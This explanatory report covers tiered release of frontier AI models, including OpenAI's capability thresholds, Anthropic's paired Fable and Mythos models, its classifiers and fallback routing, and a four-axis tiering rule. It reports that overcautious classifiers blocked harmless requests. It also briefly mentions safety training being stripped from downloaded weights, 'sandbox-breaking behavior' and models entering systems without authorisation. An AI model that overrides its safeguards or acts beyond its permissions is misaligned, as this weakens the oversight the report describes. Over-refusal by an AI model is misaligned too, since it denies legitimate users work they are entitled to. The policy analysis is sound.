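# Tiered release of frontier AI models: who gets which capabilities, what tests come first, and how developers could share standards

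## What tiered release is and where it came from

Tiered release means giving different groups of users different capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the same capabilities under different safeguards, depending on the harm that could result. A safeguard is anything that stops, limits or detects harmful use. Developers apply tiers mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time.

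Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to find an exploitable flaw in the software behind its patient records, and to write a working attack that proves the flaw is real. A criminal who plans to lock those records and demand a ransom could send the same request. Finding software flaws is dual use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says of its own products that the capability that helps to fix a vulnerability also helps a criminal to exploit it.

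When a hospital's security team and a criminal ask a model for the same attack, a developer with one rule for all users must refuse both or help both. Refusing denies the security team a tool it has every right to use, while complying gives the criminal an attack for the price of a subscription. Because the requests are worded identically, the developer can tell them apart only by checking who the user is and whether they have permission to test that system. Developers therefore need tiers, each of which is a group of users together with the capabilities, safeguards and conditions that apply to them.

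Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic compared two tiers of access to the same model, Claude Opus 5.5. In each tier, the model had five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. Under the safeguards for ordinary users, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under those for approved organisations that stage simulated attacks, the safeguards never stopped the model, and it completed 34 of the 50 attempts.

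### The working parts

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, stored in files. Anyone who has the files can run the model and retrain it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes access tiers run by regulators, collects experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from downloaded models, in one case for under $200 of computing. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot hold users to a tier. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can then require a login, watch for misuse and close accounts.

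Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals are built into its weights. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and flags or blocks harmful content. Because it is separate, the developer can switch it off for one group of users and leave it on for another. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model. Anthropic's early figures show that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered a classifier. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

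Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report that also describes the model's capabilities and safeguards. Much of what outsiders know about a new model's dangerous abilities comes from this report, which the developer writes itself.

### How capable, who and when

Arguments about release often fail to separate how capable a model may be, who may use a given capability, and when they may start. Toh and Jain argue that the debate over open and closed models obscures the difference between limiting a capability and limiting access to it. A developer that decided never to build a model above some level of danger would still have to decide who should have the models below it.

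In November 2026, Anthropic made separate choices about how fast to develop capability, when to release models and who could use them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company put off the early training of its next model from November to January, which slows the growth of capability. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, which changes when the public gets them. Earlier that month it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again one model under two names. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists them at the same price and with the same technical limits. Anyone can buy Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations that pass its checks and, through a product that scans code for flaws, to its enterprise customers.

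In a staged release, the developer opens a model to more users step by step. Tiered release gives different users different levels of access, and those differences can remain long after the last stage is over. Companies often combine the two, opening a restricted tier first and a general one some months later.

### From GPT-2 to company thresholds

Staged release came before tiered release. On 14 February 2019 the American developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model for fear that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and was releasing a much smaller one instead. Its examples of misuse were misleading news, impersonation,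 and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Many of them thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for press coverage. MIT Technology Review reported six months later that others saw the secrecy as a smart precaution.

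In May OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" and said the approach would give people time to assess each model, discuss its implications and study the effects of one stage before the next. The largest public version grew from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The first announcements give slightly lower figures for the smaller versions. From May, selected partners in AI and security could also work with the larger versions that were not yet public, so the scheme was already tiered to a small degree.

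Each stage supplied evidence for the next decision. In August OpenAI reported that, in a study by its partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The result made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models in general. By November the Cornell team had scored the versions' credibility on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gain from the last increase in size as a reason to release the full model. Other findings weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which was not enough to rely on the detector alone.

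OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. This doesn't show whether the precaution worked or the danger was small to begin with. The delay did not stop others from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI finished its release schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presented staged release as a way to make time for weighing risks and benefits as models grow.

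One weakness was that OpenAI alone chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing something unflattering.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had a deeper objection. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at nearly everything, so holding back the larger ones limited useful writing as well as convincing fake news. Anyone who had downloaded a version could also alter it. He argued that a developer who shares a model as information can never give users enough for the good uses without also enabling bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either get no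 text at all or find a substitute for the missing code online and get everything.

Shevlane's solution, which he called structured access, was to let people use the model without possessing it. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how often. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own copy. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in 2020 with GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or an API (an interface through which other software can send requests). OpenAI classified uses as generally safe, forbidden, or subject to individual review. Shevlane mentioned in passing that a developer could also offer "tiered access for different types of actors". He anticipated the objection that structured access leaves power with the developer, and replied that governments or independent bodies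 could set the access rules.

A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the options on one scale:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged
- hosted, as with a chat page
- access through an API
- downloadable
- fully open

The more open a release is, the easier it is for outsiders to study and audit the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. In her scheme, developers decide separately whether to admit everyone or only selected people, since they can restrict access to either a hosted model or a download. Restricted downloads leak more easily because people can pass the files on. Leaks can also disrupt the timing of a release. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

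Neither Shevlane nor Solaiman set a level of danger at which restrictions should begin. Companies began defining such levels in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Toh and Jain observe that the policies specify what the developer must do but include little about which users may have the capability.

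### The releases of 2026

That question became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged the risk credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. By June OpenAI was also vetting defenders, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer sensitive requests. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts how the US government intervened in June.

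| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders | Willison |
| Early June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary federal vetting of advanced models before release | O'Brien |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
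| About 12 June | Anthropic takes both models offline to comply with a US directive | O'Brien |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the US government approves | O'Brien |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders | O'Brien |
| After 26 June | Anthropic makes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available again | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers for verified security professionals | ETV Bharat |
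| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations | TecAdmin |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | TecAdmin |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models | Scripps News |

### The case for tiers and the case against

Supporters of tiers mostly argue that giving defenders a capability first lets them repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic said in April that other developers would soon have models as good at finding flaws, and that some of them might be less careful about who used them. Willison traced one repair to a bug that Anthropic's researchers had used the model to find in the operating system OpenBSD. The bug had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the maintainers had fixed it by the time Anthropic announced the model. By Anthropic's count,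 Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, a figure that rests on the partners' own reports. Supporters add that while access to a hosted model is restricted, the developer can watch how the group uses it, tighten the safeguards or withdraw access. It can do none of this once the weights are public.

Critics object first to the companies that control access. Axios describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and a security industry in which competitive advantage now depends partly on two companies' decisions about access. Those companies also earn money from the access they restrict. A second objection is that tiered release hinders people without access and people whose honest work resembles an attack. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers to catch some harmless requests. Five months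 later, the company said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 with equally robust safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suggests that many of the earlier blocks had protected nobody. The head start from restricting access may also be short. Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, a Croatian trade report from the summer, gives Anthropic's estimate that many companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and its warning that some might release them without protections against misuse.

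## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

A model that is dangerous in one subject may be harmless in most others, so a developer planning tiers starts with specific harms. In threat modelling, the usual method, the developer names a harm, describes who would cause it and by what steps, looks for the step at which most of those people fail today, and states how much help from the model with that step would call for stronger protection.

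OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack on one hospital falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves such cases to its broader safeguards. A model that let one gang attack thousands of hospitals at once could meet the threshold.

OpenAI uses five criteria. The harm must be large, and OpenAI must be able to identify a plausible way the capability could lead to it and build tests that closely track the risk. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three areas met all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the research that produces better models.

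OpenAI used the same criteria to take subjects off its list. In 2025 it dropped persuasion, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a response from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing, since a problem can need a response from society and still be the developer's responsibility. OpenAI put nuclear weapons on a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. These choices affect release tiers because a subject without a threshold has no level at which restrictions begin.

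Once a developer has listed a harm, it asks what currently stops people from causing it. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents, since each may face different obstacles. OpenAI hypothesises that the main obstacle for a novice making a known pathogen is laboratory skill, meaning the hands-on knowledge that papers leave out and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. For an expert who wants to make a new pathogen, OpenAI expects the hard parts to include the original idea and the design. It therefore set separate thresholds, with different tests, for helping novices with known threats and helping experts with new ones. If OpenAI has misjudged the obstacle, a model could look safe on every test and still help an attacker overcome the real one.

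OpenAI starts its cybersecurity assessment with three disaster scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions. For each, it asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. It also considers what the model might do without a malicious user, such as breaking into a system nobody told it to access.

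### Marginal risk

Attackers already have search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other companies' models. Marginal risk is the harm that a new model would add to what those tools allow. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance compared with using only the tools they already have. Both depend on a baseline that the developer chooses.

Suppose 2% of determined novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 7% could with the best model now on the market, and 8% could with a new model. The new model adds six percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only one over today's. A developer that uses today's baseline would probably release the model freely, and so would the next developer, whose model raises the figure to 9%. No developer would be accountable for the total increase. Using the 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it can lead a developer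 to restrict help that an attacker could get elsewhere, which makes the model less useful to honest users.

OpenAI measures capabilities against a 2021 baseline in biology and a 2024 baseline in self-improvement. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

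OpenAI added that last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it would slow such a race more than prevent one. If every developer kept its safeguards just above those of the least careful developer, standards could still sink almost to that level. The condition about overall risk gives better protection, but outsiders would struggle to check it because OpenAI makes the assessment.

### What the thresholds say

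OpenAI calls its capability thresholds High and Critical, Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, defines High as abilities that significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical as those that could open an unprecedented new route.

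| Area | High | Critical | What High triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
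| Cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without a person's help, finds and exploits zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
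| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Security controls |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help that the novice would not otherwise have had. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards then apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

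Two companies could agree on every test result and still classify the same model differently. One might use 2021 as its baseline and the other today's market, which in the invented case above would give six points and one point respectively. They might also disagree about automation. Suppose a model makes skilled hackers ten times faster but cannot complete an attack alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, reads the High cyber threshold as requiring automation and objects that models could massively boost human attackers before that point. OpenAI's wording can be read more loosely, because it introduces automation with the word "including". A company whose threshold depended only on how much a model helps a person would not face this ambiguity and would restrict the model.

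The same commentary calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also argues that misuse of hosted models is not a major concern, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for fraud or routine hacking, but weaker for a released pathogen or a self-spreading attack, where the first serious misuse might already be a disaster.

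### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity within seven months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that updates to its coding model, Codex, would reach High for the first time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High. OpenAI's tests for that level included the CVE-Bench benchmark and its own capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. By September both had become too easy for its models, and OpenAI had retired them.

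Developers can apply a capability threshold literally, so that a model crosses it only if it has the ability in question. They can also apply it as a precaution and treat a model as having crossed it unless the evidence shows that the model lacks the ability. The precautionary approach brings protection earlier, but outsiders learn less from hearing that a model has crossed the threshold, because this could mean either that the model is dangerous or that its results were inconclusive.

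OpenAI's biology rating for GPT-6 Astra depended on this kind of caution. Astra's raw scores passed OpenAI's warning marks on two of four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model had refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as a success. This raised one score from 63% to 90%, past the mark of 80%, so Astra passed the marks on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. It rated Astra High "precautionarily" and added that laboratory studies might yet change the conclusion. Counting refusals as successes makes sense when they may conceal a model's knowledge, but it gives an upper bound on ability rather than an estimate.

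OpenAI began restricting Astra before it had concluded whether the model's hacking ability reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that level after several days of tests and expert assessment. It began isolating test environments, restricting Astra's network access and strengthening the protection of its weights. It also paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". The company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

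The "cannot rule out" standard protects against discovering a dangerous capability too late, but it depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Once models get top marks on a test, the developer can no longer use it to show that a model is below the threshold, so every later model is treated as having crossed it. A company with poor tests also gains an advantage if it treats a lack of evidence of danger as a pass.

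Benchmarks alone could not settle Astra's rating. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, though, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded with another that it recalled from its training. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

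Trials on real products gave the evidence closest to the threshold's wording. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. OpenAI reports that Astra developed a working attack on a hardened browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the public release's defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

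Whether this meets the threshold depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. The supervised trials that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have read the threshold more strictly and left Astra at High. Its decision is easier to defend as a judgement about risk, because its policy treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An attacker with better tools or more time might get more out of it.

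OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was not ready for a Critical model. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates back to 2023.

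Two weeks later OpenAI applied the 2025 definition to Astra. It said safeguards must cover two dangers, misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and judged its protections against both sufficient for release. OpenAI set out these requirements, which could be called the missing Critical standard, for a model it had already built, but a threshold is meant to fix the requirements beforehand.

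### Compute, benchmarks and danger tests

No developer can run month-long expert trials on every model. Toh and Jain compare three indicators, in rising order of cost and accuracy.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Its main advantage is that a developer can measure it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order required reporting above 10<sup>26</sup>. But algorithms improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Toh and Jain would let high compute move a model into a higher tier, but would not accept low compute as a reason to keep it out.

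Benchmarks measure ability more directly and are cheap to repeat. Their weaknesses are contamination, where a model has seen the answers or related material in training, and saturation, where scores reach the top and stop distinguishing between models. Astra's ExploitBench result had both problems. Dangerous-capability tests examine the harm itself, such as uplift in biology or cyberattacks, and Toh and Jain would let them dominate in deciding who belongs in the top tier. These tests cost more than benchmarks, and their usefulness depends on how accurate the underlying threat model is.

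On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed another indicator, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (a lower score is better). According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), OpenAI regards perplexity as the nearest thing to a model's IQ and would combine it with other tests. Like compute, perplexity is a single general number, so it cannot distinguish a model that is skilled at chemistry from one that is skilled at hacking. Developers could use either figure to decide which models to examine closely, but they would still need to test a particular capability before deciding whether to restrict it.

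### Taking the highest of four axes

Danger tests do not cover everything that should determine a model's tier. A model may become riskier without knowing anything new if it can act for hours without supervision. Toh and Jain therefore rate each system on four axes in their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model. Tier 1 is for learning and is open to anyone, even anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may download.

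The axes are capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the system's domain (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the system takes the highest:

T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>)

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 regardless of its other results. Toh and Jain also want permitted access to narrow, or at least not widen, as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and they set a capability ceiling above which nobody should build a system. They give no numerical cut-offs for these limits, so a regulator would have to supply them.

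Imagine a programming tutor with these ratings:

| Axis | Invented finding | Tier indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Well above a teaching model, below the danger thresholds | 2 |
| Autonomy | Level 2: carries out plans with human checkpoints | 2 |
| Domain | General programming | 1 |
| Use and safety | Offered to students; passed its safety tests | 1 |

The tutor belongs in Tier 2. If its developer then lets it work overnight with authority to change other systems, which is autonomy level 3, T<sub>A</sub> and the tier both rise to 3, although the model itself has not changed. Averaging the new ratings would give 1.75, which rounds to Tier 2, because the harmless purpose would offset the added autonomy. The best argument for using the maximum is that it prevents this offset.

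The rule is sensitive to measurement error because a Tier 3 result on any one of the four axes puts a system in Tier 3. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 2 and each axis has an independent 10% chance of wrongly indicating Tier 3. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%. If a system belongs in Tier 3 because of only one axis, and that axis has a 10% chance of reading too low, the rule misses the system only when that error occurs and none of the other three axes wrongly reads high. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 7%. The rule is cautious, but one wrong measurement can deny access to thousands of legitimate users.

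A developer could repeat the test on any axis that indicates Tier 3 and keep the rating only if the second result agrees. With the same error rates, false alarms fall from 34% to 4%, but misses rise from 7% to 18%. The extra misses would be hard to accept for a pathogen, but perhaps not for routine hacking. Toh and Jain propose a milder remedy for missing safety evidence, placing the system one tier higher until the developer supplies it. They would also have an independent body certify tiers, so that a developer could not keep retesting until it got the rating it wanted.

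The rule also gives each system a single tier, so Astra's hacking ability would put the entire model in Tier 3, closed to the public. OpenAI instead rated Astra separately in each area (Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology, below High in self-improvement) and released it broadly while limiting its most advanced cyber work. This is reasonable for a hosted model, as long as the safeguards can separate the dangerous subject from the rest. Users can remove those safeguards from an open-weight model, so its most dangerous capability has to determine the tier for the whole model.

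## Designing what each tier of users can do

After deciding which capability to restrict, a developer must choose where to stop a dangerous request. It can withhold the whole model from the public. It can offer everyone the same model but relax the safeguards for some users. It can train a permissive version, which refuses fewer sensitive requests, for vetted users (people and organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked). Or it can pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic and OpenAI used all four designs between them in 2026, often more than one in the same product.

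### Withholding the whole model

When a developer withholds a model, the main check happens at login. The developer allows only approved accounts to use it and turns away all others, even if their requests are harmless.

Anthropic used this design for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The outside launch partners in its *Project Glasswing* were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. They used the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

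Anthropic charged participants $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model wrote. (Tokens are the pieces of words developers use to measure text.) Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if 50 organisations had shared the credits equally.

Anthropic does not say on the programme's page whether classifiers blocked the partners' requests or only recorded them. Blocking would have interrupted the work the partners had joined to do, while recording would only have helped Anthropic notice misuse afterwards. The terms for Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June, were clearer. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners and required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

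Withholding a model mainly hurts people who have no interest in hacking. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Outsiders got an idea of what they had been missing when Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change, unrelated to hacking, across 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a team more than two months. This is one customer's estimate, published by the seller.

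Google has restricted new models for shorter periods. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), and TecAdmin gives the release date as 13 October. Google then gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and made it generally available on 10 November. Waiting two weeks inconveniences ordinary users very little, but it gives defenders much less time than the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Finding a flaw is often quicker than getting every affected organisation to install the repair.

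### One model behind different safeguards

Anthropic's paired Fable and Mythos models follow this design. Classifiers first check each request to Fable, and if they don't flag it, the model answers with its full ability. Requests to Mythos skip some of those checks.

Fable 5's classifiers covered three subjects. In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocked penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), bug bounties (paid searches for flaws), password attacks and exploit writing. It acknowledged that security professionals do these things every day, and that their legitimacy depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expected to keep blocking them until it could better limit access to people it trusted.

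Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. With Fable 5, it extended the restriction to most requests in biology and chemistry. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

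The third subject was distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Distillation can undermine tiered access, because the competitor may release much of the copied ability without any safeguards.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, according to Help Net Security. By Anthropic's count, it blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

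TecAdmin describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but not every user gets both sets relaxed. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security teams get relaxed cybersecurity safeguards, but the biology safeguards stay on. Anthropic's plan in June for biomedical researchers was the reverse, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. A hospital's security team and a gene-therapy laboratory could therefore both have special access to the same model, but its safeguards could block each from doing the other's work.

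#### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

In October Anthropic split its cyber programme, which had offered a single level of access, into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins and the development of attack tools. Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moves Glasswing members to Specialized Access. People without special access can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code.

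Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. It also prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent", but this rule doesn't cover attackers who hide their intent. These prohibitions are conditions of use, which a classifier may or may not be able to enforce. A user who violates them can lose access, but possibly only after carrying out an attack.

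The two higher tiers also limit the number of users per organisation, to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user, so a company on such a plan cannot restrict it to security staff. An attacker who takes over any user's login there, such as an accountant's, also gets the relaxed safeguards.

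Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, without joining a tier. Anthropic also lets approved companies apply to build defensive products on its models, as long as customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. This is a sensible way to spread the benefit, since a water company that wants a list of flaws in its software doesn't need a model that will write attacks on request.

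#### Limited cyber features in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it released broadly while limiting the most advanced cyber work. It has kept this arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which it rates as Critical in cybersecurity. TecAdmin reports that both launched with tighter safeguards, which OpenAI says restrict some legitimate security testing and vulnerability research. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so a developer's most expensive model is no longer the only one that needs these safeguards.

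### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system sends it to a Claude Opus model instead and tells the user. Fable 5 used Opus 4.8 for all flagged requests, while Fable 5.2 uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and the newer Opus 5 for biology. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. In that case, Anthropic suggests rewording the request or, for defensive security work, applying to its verification programme.

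Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's programming tool in April to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records changes to code. The tool returned an error about "violative cyber content" and a link to the verification programme. This was before Fable and its fallback existed, and a weaker model's answer would have been more useful than the error message.

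The fallback also limits what an attacker gains from a flagged request. At most, the attacker gets help from the weaker model, which anyone can already use. This protection depends on the weaker model being safe enough for the public and on the classifier catching harmful requests. If the classifier misses one, Fable answers it with its full capabilities.

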